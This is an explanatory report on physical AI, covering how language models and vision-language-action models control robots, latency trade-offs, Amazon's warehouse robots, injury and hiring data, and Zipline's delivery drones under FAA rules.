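# Physical AI in warehouses, factories, laboratories, drones and weapons, and the arrival of frontier models on hardware

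## How an AI model controls a machine

Physical AI, or embodied AI, means AI systems that take in sensor data and control a machine that acts in the physical world. The machine may be a warehouse cart, a drone, an arm on a laboratory bench or a two-legged humanoid. Robots are much older than physical AI, and most robots in use today work without it. A welding arm in a car plant repeats one programmed movement thousands of times. It doesn't need to see the car body because engineers have arranged the line so that every body stops in the same place. AI becomes necessary when the surroundings change between attempts and the machine has to sense them before it moves.

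Since 2022, researchers have increasingly built machine control on language models, the large neural networks behind chatbots, many of which now read images as well as text. These models have broader knowledge of objects and instructions than any collection of robot recordings could provide. They are also large and slow, so much of the engineering in this field aims to use that knowledge while still producing commands fast enough for a moving machine.

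### The control loop

To move a cup from a table into a basket, a robot arm's controller repeats five steps. It first collects images from cameras and joint angles from sensors. It interprets these readings to locate the cup, the basket and the arm's gripper. It then plans the next movement, such as closing the gripper, and carries it out by sending commands to the motors. Finally, it checks the result against new readings, and if the cup has slipped, the next round starts from where the cup now lies. The program or neural network that turns sensor readings into the next movement is called a policy. In many modern systems, one network interprets the readings, plans the movement and produces the motor commands in a single computation.

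Checking is the easiest step to leave out. In an Anthropic exercise with a four-legged robot, a team using a program largely written by the company's model Claude told the robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds. A table stood less than five metres away, with the rival team behind it. The command fixed the speed and duration in advance, so the robot could not stop early in response to anything it sensed, and the organiser had to grab it and switch it off.

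Each step also takes time. *Latency* is the delay between an observation and the action based on it, and the AI model causes only part of it. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports measurements for one robot. The computer receives the camera image after about 50 milliseconds, the model takes another 62, and the robot's motion follows the command 15 milliseconds later. The total is about 127 milliseconds, and the model accounts for slightly less than half.

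### Layers that run at different speeds

One program rarely does all of this, because the parts of the job have different deadlines. The lowest layer is fast motor control. On a drone, this is the flight controller, firmware that sends commands straight to the motors and keeps the aircraft level without input from a pilot. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) compares it to breathing and reflexes in a human. The next layer is often a learned policy. A walking policy for a robot dog, for example, takes a speed and a direction and coordinates twelve joints to produce them. Above that is a planner, which may take seconds to break an order such as "clear the table" into steps. Where many machines share a building, fleet software assigns the jobs and routes, and it can treat each robot as a point on a map.

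A *control interface* is the set of commands through which a model acts on a robot. These commands range from motor forces at the lowest layer to "walk forward" near the top. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) connected the same language models to several robot bodies through different interfaces, and found that a model's score depended as much on the body and the interface as on the model. The claim that a language model "controls a robot" therefore means little unless it specifies which layer the model commands.

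### Four ways for a language model to enter the loop

A language model can write a control program that then runs without it. The program is ordinary code, a function that maps sensor readings to motor commands. It runs as fast as any other software, so the model's speed doesn't matter once the robot is moving. However, the code handles only the situations it was written for. This approach accounts for much of the work with robot dogs in Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, and with a small indoor drone in Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*.

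A model can also act as a planner while the machine is running and leave the movements to a policy. Current planners of this kind, called *embodied reasoning models*, interpret the scene, plan the steps and check progress. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 takes in images, video and sound but outputs only text and calls to other software, never joint angles. Such a planner can also supervise the robot. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes the model stopping a humanoid when a person came near and resuming once the area was clear.

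Developers can also retrain a model that already reads images and text, using recordings of robots at work. The result is a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. People make most of these recordings by steering robots by remote control, which is expensive. Robotic Learning, a newsletter on the field, puts the price of good data at about $118 an hour in early 2026, down from roughly $340 two years earlier.

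Finally, a general-purpose model with no robot training can issue the movement targets itself. It looks at an image, names the position the gripper should move to, and looks again. Phillip Isola of MIT compares the model to a puppeteer. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), Isola treats the speed at which such control could spread as its most important consequence, because a robot with an internet connection would need no new chips or sensors, only software that exposes its cameras and motors to the model. Isola adds that this access could be vulnerable to hackers. Direct control also requires a model to keep to a command format and stop when it should, which a planner hardly needs to do. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, which put models directly into a drone's control loop, small open models navigated well but failed at both.

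### From SayCan to small, fast VLAs

The planning approach came first. Asked to help with a spilled drink, a language model of 2022 might well suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that has none. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this in a Google system by the name of SayCan. The robot had a stock of trained skills, such as "find a sponge", each with its own short description. For every skill the system computed two probabilities and multiplied them:

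score = p(the description is a sensible next step, given the instruction) × p(the skill succeeds, given the present state)

PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), supplied the first factor, and a separately trained network supplied the second from the robot's camera images. "Pick up the sponge" fits a spill well, but when no sponge is in view its second factor is close to zero, so "find a sponge" gets the highest score. The robot performed the highest-scoring skill, then the system added that skill to the text and scored the options again, repeating this until "done" scored highest.

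On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time. Without the second factor, it chose a correct plan only 67% of the time. In a real office kitchen, planning success fell slightly to 81% and execution success fell to 60%, so most of the additional failures came from the robot's movements. The second factor was also SayCan's only source of information about its surroundings, so the system might not detect that a skill had failed.

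Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, used one model for both planning and movement by representing a robot arm's movements as text. They described each movement with eight numbers: one to signal the end of the task, three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. They divided each continuous quantity into 256 steps and gave each step its own token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. Then they trained existing vision-language models on robot recordings and web data together. The trained model could pick out a rock as an improvised hammer, which the robot data had not shown it, but its physical skills were limited to those in the recordings. It was also slow: the largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran on a cloud service and gave one to three commands a second, while a version with 5 billion gave about five.

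Later VLAs got faster by shrinking and by changing how they produce movement. RT-2 wrote out its numbers one after another. Many newer models instead add an *action expert*, a small network that refines random noise into a smooth trajectory in a few passes. They also predict an *action chunk*, a whole sequence of movements from one observation of the scene. π0, which the company Physical Intelligence released in 2024, has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, according to the newsletter Understanding Robots. By July 2026, *TurboVLA* (2026) had described a model that ran 32 times a second on one consumer graphics card, using less than a gigabyte of its memory. The largest VLAs in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, Understanding Robots reports, compared with an estimated trillions for a frontier model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The small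 models lose long-range planning and some of the ability to cope with unfamiliar settings, so developers now often add a large model back as a planner, much as in SayCan.

Speed figures are ambiguous when a model sends movements in chunks. "Fifty commands a second" may mean that the robot looks at the world fifty times a second, or that it looks once and then plays fifty stored movements. In an experiment for *vla.cpp* (2026), an arm played 25 movements at 20 per second, which takes 1.25 seconds, and then stood still until the next chunk arrived. Its actual rate is the number of movements divided by the total playing and waiting time. This gives about 18 movements a second with a wait of 0.11 seconds, and about 5 with a wait of 3.65 seconds; the measured rates were 17.7 and 5.0. In both cases the arm acted on an outdated image for more than a second.

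### What a delay costs

Berman and colleagues estimate that legged robots need roughly 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the language models they tested produced 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. This was about 200 to 400 times too slow to keep a humanoid upright, so the researchers had to stop the simulated clock while each model generated its next command. Inference speed would have to double about eight times to close the gap.

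Writing commands in chunks does not solve this problem for balancing. A model would have to write 200 to 400 commands in advance to cover its own pause, and it cannot react to small slips and pushes that have not happened yet.

A drone keeps moving when the model controlling it pauses. The flight controller keeps it level and in the air, and it continues under the last command it received, even if there is an obstacle ahead. At 15 metres a second, it covers 45 metres during a three-second pause. With reasoning switched on, a typical turn in the same experiments took 15 to 60 seconds, long enough for a drone at that speed to cover 225 to 900 metres. An arm bolted to a table can hold still during a pause, which is why Berman and colleagues consider a stationary arm controlled by a language model already plausible in laboratories and light manufacturing.

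### On the machine or in a data centre

An *on-device model* runs on the machine's own computer and needs no network. A model in a data centre can use far more powerful chips but has to wait for the connection, so which is quicker depends on the link. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculated delays for π0 in several set-ups, and *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) converted them into missed control steps for a robot that takes 50 steps a second. The last column shows how far the drone, flying at 15 metres a second, would travel during each delay.

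| Where the model runs | Delay | Control steps missed | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's own chip (Jetson Thor) | 52.6 ms | 2 | 0.8 m |
| Nearby server, Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 0 | 0.1 m |
| Nearby server, 5G | 27.8 ms | 1 | 0.4 m |
| Nearby server, 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 | 1.1 m |
| Fast cloud, wired | 23.4 ms | 1 | 0.4 m |
| Slow cloud, 4G | 273.4 ms | 13 | 4.1 m |

The figures are optimistic because they assume that software uses the chip's full capacity. In Jiang and colleagues' only comparison with a real system, the hardware reached 73 to 83% of the calculated speed. Still, it is surprising that a server is faster than the onboard computer when the network is good. A server can also run bigger models. By the same calculation, a VLA with 81 billion parameters would run almost ten times a second on a data-centre chip, whereas one with 17 billion would run only twice a second on the robot.

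Power use is another reason to run a robot's model on a separate computer. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) cites a loss of up to about 45% of battery life when a robot runs its VLA on board, and proposes one local server for many factory robots.

The connection can also drop, and a two-legged robot has to keep its balance when it does. Where each part of the software runs therefore depends on what would happen to the machine if no answer came. Balance, motor control and an emergency stop have to run on board. Planning and fleet software can run in a data centre, because a late plan usually only delays the work, provided the machine can wait safely. A VLA can run on a server if it controls a fixed arm connected by cable, but a machine that moves through places with poor reception needs its own copy on board. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics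 On-Device 2* is a VLA for such machines.

Some designs divide the work between the robot and a remote server. The system in *Gemini Robotics* (2025) kept its large backbone in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot. A new chunk of commands took about 250 milliseconds from observation to movement, and the chunks supplied the arm with 50 commands a second. Jiang and colleagues estimate that splitting a model as small as π0 is usually slower than running all of it on the robot, because the server has to send large intermediate results. A split makes more sense when the backbone is too large to run on the robot. In VLA-ULAP (2026), a remote VLA supplies some of the chunks, and a predictor on the robot with 7.4 million parameters produces the others in 20.7 milliseconds each.

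### Who is in control

How much a machine does by itself is a separate matter from which model it uses. In *scripted* operation, engineers fix every movement beforehand, as with the welding arm. In *teleoperation*, a person steers from a distance, often with a headset or a small copy of the robot's arm. A *supervised* machine acts alone for stretches and relies on people for the rest. For example, Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot, unloads boxes from containers unaided, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, reserves *autonomous* for systems that perceive, decide and act without human control, and notes that this excludes the large majority of industrial robots now installed.

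These categories can apply to different layers of one machine. When a person steers a robot dog with a joystick, its route is teleoperated, but it balances autonomously. Video of a robot at work seldom shows whether it is teleoperated or autonomous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AgiBot, a Chinese maker, has about 100 humanoids that run up to 17 hours a day under remote control. Fluent movement by one of these robots is evidence of the operator's skill and of good hardware.

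### Service, pilot and demonstration

A robot that looks finished in a video can still be years from daily use. Rivière and Denain grade robot tasks on a scale that runs from early research through laboratory validation and pilot deployment to production, where a robot does paid work at the required quality. Driverless cars provide examples of the last two stages. In late 2025, Waymo was selling about 284,000 rides a week in California, while state records listed pilot trips by its competitor Zoox, which are tests and usually free.

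A *demonstration* is less demanding than either. Its makers choose the place and the objects, often show only the best attempt, and may speed up the video. In one of the more informative demonstrations, an uncut hour of video, a humanoid robot from the company Figure sorted packages with about 95% accuracy at roughly a quarter of a worker's pace. According to Rivière and Denain's interviews with roboticists, warehouse robots in regular use are more than 99% accurate, possibly 99.9%. At those rates, the humanoid would make about fifty errors per thousand packages and the warehouse robots between one and ten, and someone has to deal with each error.

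A *pilot*, or proof of concept, takes place on real premises during real working hours, but in a limited area and usually with the developer's engineers nearby. When Stanford HAI surveyed humanoids, most were at this stage or an earlier one. Many of their makers provided intended uses and delivery dates instead of operating data.

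## Amazon's warehouse robots

Amazon runs the largest robot fleet in routine service. It started in 2012 by buying Kiva Systems, a maker of wheeled robots that bring shelves of goods to workers. In June 2025 it delivered its millionth robot, to a warehouse in Japan, and it says the fleet works across more than 300 sites. Most of these robots are still small platforms that carry shelves, according to Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026).

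AWSInsider's *The Rise of Amazon AI Robots* (2025) gives one million as the number of robots Amazon has deployed since 2012, a running total that could include retired machines. News reports often compare it with Amazon's 1.576 million employees, but Business News This Week's *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era* points out that the employee figure covers all of the company's businesses worldwide.

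### Carriers and arms

In a traditional warehouse, workers walk the aisles to collect orders. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, a carrier called Hercules drives under a set of fabric shelves, or *pod*, lifts it and takes it to a station, where a person removes the product. Hercules can move 567 kilograms, and a larger model, Titan, can lift twice as much. On sorting floors, Pegasus robots carry one package each and eject it at the right chute with a small conveyor belt. The carriers travel between fixed points on a grid, and a central program assigns their jobs. They have to interpret little of their surroundings because Amazon has arranged the floor for them.

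Amazon uses robot arms to handle individual objects. Robin, which Amazon began testing in 2021, uses eight suction cups to lift packages one at a time from a jumbled pile. Cardinal stacks packages of up to 23 kilograms tightly in wheeled carts. Sparrow handles products before they are boxed, and Amazon says the latest version can handle more than 200 million different products. All three rely on cameras and suction. Vulcan, the newest of the four, also has force sensors. The Argentine news site Infobae, citing an Amazon finance executive, reports that the number of arms should more than double in 2026.

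### How Vulcan uses touch

Amazon needs force sensing because of the way it stores goods. Each pod has dozens of small bins, and workers pack them tightly with unrelated products behind elastic bands. A camera can show that a bin looks full, but not how far a row of bagged shirts would give way if pushed. People put items into these bins more than 14 billion times a year.

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon machine that does this job. The machine matches the company's description of Vulcan, and Aaron Parness, who speaks for Vulcan in Amazon's announcement, is a co-author. A person first checks each item for damage and places it on a conveyor; one person can feed three machines. Each machine keeps up to 32 items waiting on a wall of slots. When a pod arrives, cameras photograph it, and neural networks trained to allow for the elastic bands partly blocking the view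 estimate what is in each bin and how much space is left. A planning program then chooses an item, a bin and one of a fixed set of movements. A hook pulls the bands aside while the arm grips the item between two paddles with built-in conveyor belts. If the gap in the bin is large enough, the belts feed the item straight in. If not, the arm first slides a thin aluminium plank into the bin and sweeps the contents to one side.

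A sensor at the base of the plank measures forces and torques along three axes. During a sweep, the controller regulates force in the direction of the push and position in all other directions, so the plank moves far against soft clothing but stops early against a rigid box. Its stopping point shows how wide the gap is. If the gap is too narrow, the machine keeps the item and sends it back to the wall. If the item hits something on its way in, the belts stall or the paddles stay too far apart, and the machine pulls the item back.

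These measurements also improve the next attempt at the same bin. Estimates from cameras alone were too low by 36 millimetres on average, because camera images don't show how much the contents will compress. Adding data from an earlier push reduced the average error to 0.15 millimetres. Individual estimates still varied almost as widely, with a standard deviation of 34 millimetres compared with 40 before.

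None of this involves a language model. Engineers wrote the movements, and learning enters mainly through the networks that interpret the images, which take between 5 and 80 milliseconds each on a consumer graphics card. The motor controller runs 500 times a second. In a later version, learned models also help to choose the next move. For each possible combination of item, bin and movement, they predict the chance of success and the time needed, and the planner computes

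expected rate = p(success) × (N + 1) / (T + t₁) + p(failure) × N / (T + t₀)

where N is the number of items stored so far, T is the time spent so far, and t₁ and t₀ are the times that a successful and a failed attempt would take. The machine accepts more risk when it has fallen behind, for example because the arriving pods are nearly full. In a trial at one machine, this method stored 326 items an hour, against 308 for a simpler rule that favoured whichever type of movement had succeeded most often.

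Hudson and colleagues had people check the outcomes of 100,000 attempts to store an item in a working warehouse. The machine stored the item correctly 85.9% of the time. In another 9.3% of attempts it failed but kept hold of the item, which only lost time. The remaining 4.8% were defects, mostly items that fell on the floor, and 0.24% of all attempts damaged something. Placing an item in free space succeeded 91% of the time, and sweeping only 67%. Based on the reported times for successes and failures, the machine would store about 290 items in an hour of only free-space placements and about 156 in an hour of only sweeps, not counting time to change pods.

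In March 2025, Amazon's Vulcan robots averaged 224 items an hour, close to the 243 averaged by people on the same floor. But their rate of 48 defects per thousand attempts is far above the one to ten errors per thousand that roboticists told Rivière and Denain to expect from warehouse robots in regular use. People also still handle liquids and other goods unsuitable for the robots. Thubron's *Amazon hits 1 million warehouse robots, nearly matching its human workforce* describes a site where Vulcan can handle about 75% of a million products. Vulcan has worked in Spokane, Washington, and Hamburg since 2025, and Amazon plans to expand its use in 2027. It is currently somewhere between a pilot and routine service. Hudson and colleagues also suggest using the robots only to fill the top rows of the pods, which would make human stowers an estimated 4.5% faster and mean they no longer need step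 ladders.

### DeepFleet, a model of robot traffic

A couple of thousand carriers on one floor get in each other's way. DeepFleet is Amazon's attempt to predict where that will happen. It is a *foundation model*, a large model that learns one general prediction task from a great deal of data and that developers then adapt to other uses. The best-known foundation models are language models, but DeepFleet is trained on robot movements and cannot chat or take orders in words.

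Amazon Robotics' *DeepFleet* (2025) describes a model that predicts how warehouse robots will move. It represents the warehouse floor as a graph, a set of points with permitted moves between them. Each robot has a position, a heading, a destination and a load status, and it can drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait. The model uses recent states and moves to predict what each robot will do next, then uses that prediction to make the next one. Amazon trained the model on data from its working warehouses, where the company can record the movements of hundreds of thousands of robots.

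Amazon knows the rules its robots follow, so it could in principle simulate them. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that simulating so many robots faster than real time would take too much computing power, and that route planning already uses all the available computing time. A trained network can produce a forecast with much less computation.

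The researchers compared four designs. The robot-centric design models one robot at a time, using data on its immediate neighbourhood. The robot-floor design gives each robot a view of the entire floor. The image-floor design treats the floor as a picture with one pixel per location, and the graph-floor design works on the graph itself. Each model repeatedly predicted 60 seconds of traffic over seven days of data from seven floors that were not in its training data. The position error in the table is the average distance between the predicted and the real path, after the best alignment in time. The congestion error is the relative error in the predicted share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way. If robots lose 20% of their time, a congestion error of 3.4% means the forecast is off by about 0.7 percentage points.

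| Design | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

The robot-centric model did best on most measures, although its input covers only the 30 nearest robots and the 100 nearest grid points and objects. The robot-floor model was better at predicting when robots load and unload. The image-floor model failed outright, with robots jumping across the floor from one second to the next. The comparison is rough because the models differed in size and training data, but the two that rely on local interactions did well with far fewer parameters, which makes sense because a traffic jam spreads from one robot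 to its neighbours.

Amazon's best-known claim about DeepFleet is that it cuts the fleet's travel time by 10%. Travel time is the time robots spend driving, which is only part of the time an order takes. If a robot drives for half its working day and waits at stations for the rest, a 10% cut in driving frees 5% of its day. Amazon's announcement gives no baseline or method for the figure, which does not appear in the paper *DeepFleet*. The paper tests only how well the models predict traffic, and those predictions can shorten routes only if another program uses them to redirect robots.

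Amazon's accounts of how it uses DeepFleet don't quite agree. Amazon Science calls the 10% a gain in "the efficiency of our robot deployments" and says that DeepFleet already helps assign tasks, but the same article ends by describing congestion forecasts as the first use and task assignment as a longer-term goal. The 10% is best read as a company estimate, while the prediction results come with a published test.

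### Proteus, Blue Jay and Digit

Amazon's warehouse robots are supposed to start taking instructions in ordinary language with the next version of Proteus, a low wheeled robot that moves carts. The current Proteus dates from 2022 and only moves carts, which weigh close to 400 kilograms, in the loading areas of 25 American warehouses. Amazon calls it fully autonomous because it can find its way around people in open areas. The new version, unveiled in June 2026, is supposed to work throughout the building. An employee will say what needs moving, and the robot will work out the priority, route and timing, according to FashionUnited's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robots*.

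A language model in this role would be a planner, and its slowness would matter less than misunderstanding a request. The robot could drive perfectly and still deliver the wrong cart. It is not yet known how often the new Proteus would make this mistake in a busy warehouse. The robot was in a laboratory pilot when Dent (2026) reported on it in *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*, and Amazon plans to introduce it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

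AWSInsider listed Blue Jay, a ceiling-mounted system, among Amazon's newest robots in November 2025, but Amazon dropped it within six months of its launch. Amazon's notice to sellers, *One million robots now operating in fulfillment centers*, had named Blue Jay alongside Hercules and Vulcan as one of the robots at work. Such lists mix robots that have been in service for years with new ones that may be dropped within a year.

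Some warehouses are trying humanoids instead. Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, does paid work for the logistics company GXO, and Amazon introduced it in its operations in 2023. It is 175 centimetres tall, weighs 65 kilograms and can walk, squat and carry things in clasp-like hands. Its shape lets it use aisles and shelves built for people, whereas Hercules needs a floor laid out for it. But Digit must keep its balance while it works, and Hercules runs on wheels and moves loads almost nine times Digit's weight.

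### Injuries

Amazon says that robots make warehouse work safer by taking over heavy lifting and long walks. The most detailed test of this claim is an April 2025 study in *ILR Review* by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, which compared injuries at Amazon's robotic and traditional warehouses between 2016 and 2019. The sample was more than 150 warehouses according to Spider's Web, or more than 140 according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. The increase in minor injuries was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025).

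The effect on total injuries depends on the initial mix of severe and non-severe cases. If a warehouse began with 50 of each, it would end up with 30 severe and about 89 non-severe injuries, raising the total from 100 to about 119. The total would fall only if severe injuries had initially outnumbered non-severe ones by nearly two to one.

The likely cause of the minor injuries is the pace of work. When robots bring the shelves to workers, the workers lose the walk between shelves, which was a natural break from lifting and reaching. Carrier Management (2020), citing an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, reported that Amazon expected workers to scan about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones. The study also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. According to 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), those in robotic warehouses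 described the work as physically lighter but more mentally draining because of the repetition and speed.

This explanation fits the pattern, but Amazon did not choose at random which warehouses got robots, so other differences between the buildings could account for part of the result. The data also end before Robin, Cardinal, Sparrow and Vulcan arrived, so they mostly show the effect of bringing shelves to people. A robotic arm that takes over the reaching could have a different effect.

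The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American unions, analyzed injury records that Amazon had filed with the government. It found that robotic warehouses had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at Amazon's other warehouses, according to OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*. This conflicts with the journal study, which found fewer severe injuries at robotic sites in overlapping years. Some of the gap may arise because "serious" and "severe" injuries are defined differently. Comparing rates alone also cannot separate the effect of the robots from the effects of a building's size, its products or its managers' targets.

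In December 2024, a US Senate committee under Bernie Sanders finished an 18-month investigation, which found that Amazon's warehouses had 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. That figure does not isolate the effect of robots. Sanders made a more direct comparison in a letter to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, citing internal company data in which warehouses with robots had a 28% higher injury rate than those without.

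Amazon rejected the committee's conclusions and says the union reports use old data. iProUP's *Amazon amplía su flota de robots y crecen las dudas* reports the company's claim that since 2019 it has cut its overall rate of recordable incidents by 43% and its rate of incidents that caused lost working time by 70%. These are company-wide averages, which can fall even if a gap between robotic and traditional sites persists. Current injury rates for each type of warehouse would be more informative than either side's totals.

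### Hiring

In October 2025, *The New York Times* reported on internal Amazon documents projecting that robots would let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027 and 600,000 by 2033. The later figure equals about half of Amazon's American workforce, which *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) puts at almost 1.2 million. The 600,000 are jobs Amazon might otherwise have added as it grew, and the documents did not set out a plan to dismiss that many people. Amazon objected that the documents were taken out of context and reflected one team's ideas, not its overall hiring plan.

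The company points to new technical jobs instead. Its advanced warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more people in reliability, maintenance and engineering. That figure covers only those roles, so it doesn't show whether the building employs more people in total. Thubron reported in 2025 that Amazon's warehouses averaged about 670 employees each, the lowest number in 16 years. Amazon's total headcount is a poor measure of how much human work the robots have replaced, because the company can keep hiring while needing fewer people for each package.

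## Delivery drones

Amazon lays out its warehouse floors to suit its robots, but it can't do the same for the neighbourhoods where its delivery drones fly. Several companies, including Zipline, Amazon's Prime Air and the Google offshoot Wing, now regularly deliver to American homes by drone. Of these three, Zipline has published the most about how its aircraft work. It began in 2016 by flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda with small fixed-wing planes that drop packages by parachute. Its newer aircraft, Platform 2, can hover and has delivered takeaway meals and groceries to backyards in Arkansas and Texas since 2025.

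### From order to drop

The customer orders in an app. Zipline's cloud software tracks orders, aircraft and weather, and shifts drones between areas ahead of busy periods such as dinner. At the restaurant, an employee puts the food in the drawer of a loading station, which checks its size and weight. The employee then types in a code to call a drone. The drone stays in the air and lowers a pod, a white box about the size of a gym bag, to collect the order.

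In flight, an onboard computer turns sensor readings into commands for the motors and control surfaces. Zipline's safety chief, Eric Watson, says in *Inside Zipline’s Autonomous System*, a podcast by Zipline investor Sequoia Capital, that corrected satellite navigation gives the drone's position to within centimetres. Zipline's drones also report their positions to each other, and if two are on course to collide, one climbs and the other descends.

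Other aircraft are harder to avoid because they may not report their position. Many do so through a radio system called ADS-B, and Zipline's drones can receive these signals. To detect the rest, the company developed small microphones that can pick up an aircraft up to 3.2 kilometres away in any direction, according to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*. If another aircraft comes too close, the drone is supposed to turn away and circle until the sky is clear. Zipline first ran the avoidance software without letting it steer, and engineers checked after each flight whether its decisions would have been right, according to Popular Science's *These drones can avoid midair collisions by listening for other aircraft*.

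At the customer's home, the drone hovers about 100 metres up, slightly upwind, and lowers the pod on a line. Satellite navigation can bring the pod to the right backyard, but nobody has measured the coordinates of the patio table, so the pod selects the delivery spot itself. According to Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America’s backyards*, the pod has two infrared cameras to estimate depth, a wide-angle colour camera, and thrusters that move it sideways against the wind. If the table is covered in drinks, the pod can aim for the ground beside it. Doors in the pod's base open, the package falls about 2.5 centimetres, and the drone reels the pod back in.

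Learned models matter most in this choice of a drop point. A job advert, Zipline's *Autonomy Droid Perception SWE* (2026), describes neural networks that turn images from several cameras into a labelled 3D model of the scene. The networks have to run on a computer the size of Nvidia's Jetson boards, and a separate motion planner uses their output to decide how the pod should move. Another Zipline advert describes larger vision models that run on the ground and use aerial survey images to predict whether a drone can deliver to an address. Conventional flight control appears to keep the aircraft level and on course.

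### Failures and supervision

Zipline's drones carry two flight computers. Both receive all the sensor data and issue commands, while a third, smaller computer monitors them and selects which one controls the motors. If the monitor fails, the computer then in control keeps flying the drone. Watson describes a recent case in which the main computer had a fault after a delivery, the backup took over, and the drone flew home. Satellite navigation can fail too, for example when a solar flare distorts the signals, so the aircraft has other ways to navigate. Since the flight software runs on board and needs no commands from a person, a lost connection should not by itself bring the drone down. As a last resort, the drone has a parachute. Zipline's chief executive, Keller Cliffton, says parachute landings happened "very often" in the first few years and are now very rare.

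When Zipline started in the United States, each drone needed its own pilot to watch it. The ratio later rose to 3, 6, 20 and then 40 drones per person. Zipline (2026) listed approval for 100 in slides for a regional meeting of the UN's aviation agency. If a supervisor divided an hour equally among 100 aircraft, each would get 36 seconds. Nobody can act as a backup pilot for that many aircraft, so the software has to detect most problems and alert the supervisor.

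By July 2026 Zipline had made more than 2.5 million deliveries worldwide. Cliffton put the company at almost 5,000 flights a day in mid-2026 and expected more than 30,000 a day by the end of the year. Amazon says Prime Air now makes nearly 6,000 flights a day, according to WSVN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*. Fortune (2026) reported that Prime Air had 11 bases in August and planned to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of 2026. Scientific American reports that Wing has made almost half a million deliveries since 2012. That figure may be too low, because the magazine counts only about 16,000 deliveries for Amazon, which reports hundreds of thousands for 2026 alone.

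Cliffton also says Zipline has flown 140 million miles, or 225 million kilometres, with "zero safety incidents". This evidently doesn't count parachute landings, and in its slides the company makes the narrower claim of no injuries or deaths. The older fixed-wing planes flew most of the distance. The slides list 350,000 commercial flights for the American service, which would total about 14 million kilometres even if every flight had covered Platform 2's full one-way range of 39 kilometres.

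Zipline's safety record is good, but still too short to show how safe its drones would be at the scale it plans. After 2.3 million flights without an injury, the standard 95% upper limit on the injury rate is three divided by the number of flights, or about one injury per 770,000 flights. Zipline wants to make a million deliveries a day, and an injury rate at that limit would mean more than one injury a day.

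### Flight beyond the operator's sight

American rules for most commercial drones, known as Part 107, require a pilot or a chain of observers to keep the aircraft in view throughout the flight. Flying out of their sight requires an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. A delivery company can't make money if it has to post observers along every route.

The companies therefore work under special permissions from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Zipline has an air carrier certificate and an exemption that lets it make paid deliveries beyond its operators' sight. In the FAA's *Petition for Exemption* (2023), the company asked to use its systems for detecting other aircraft instead of human observers, and the agency agreed that year. The permissions are specific, so Zipline needed the agency to amend its operating terms, after an environmental assessment, before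 it could expand around Dallas, according to the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2025).

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to make such flights routine. Drones would have to stay below about 120 metres and take off from approved sites with controlled access, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The rule would also set requirements for aircraft design, separation from other traffic and cybersecurity. According to AirData, a drone software company, it would cover drones of up to about 600 kilograms, compared with 25 under Part 107, and make an organisation responsible instead of an individual pilot.

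The FAA expects these flights to be mainly autonomous, with little or no involvement from the person supervising them. It therefore proposed not to require a pilot's certificate, DroneXL (2025) reported. The aircraft would then have to stay clear of others without a trained pilot ready to take over.

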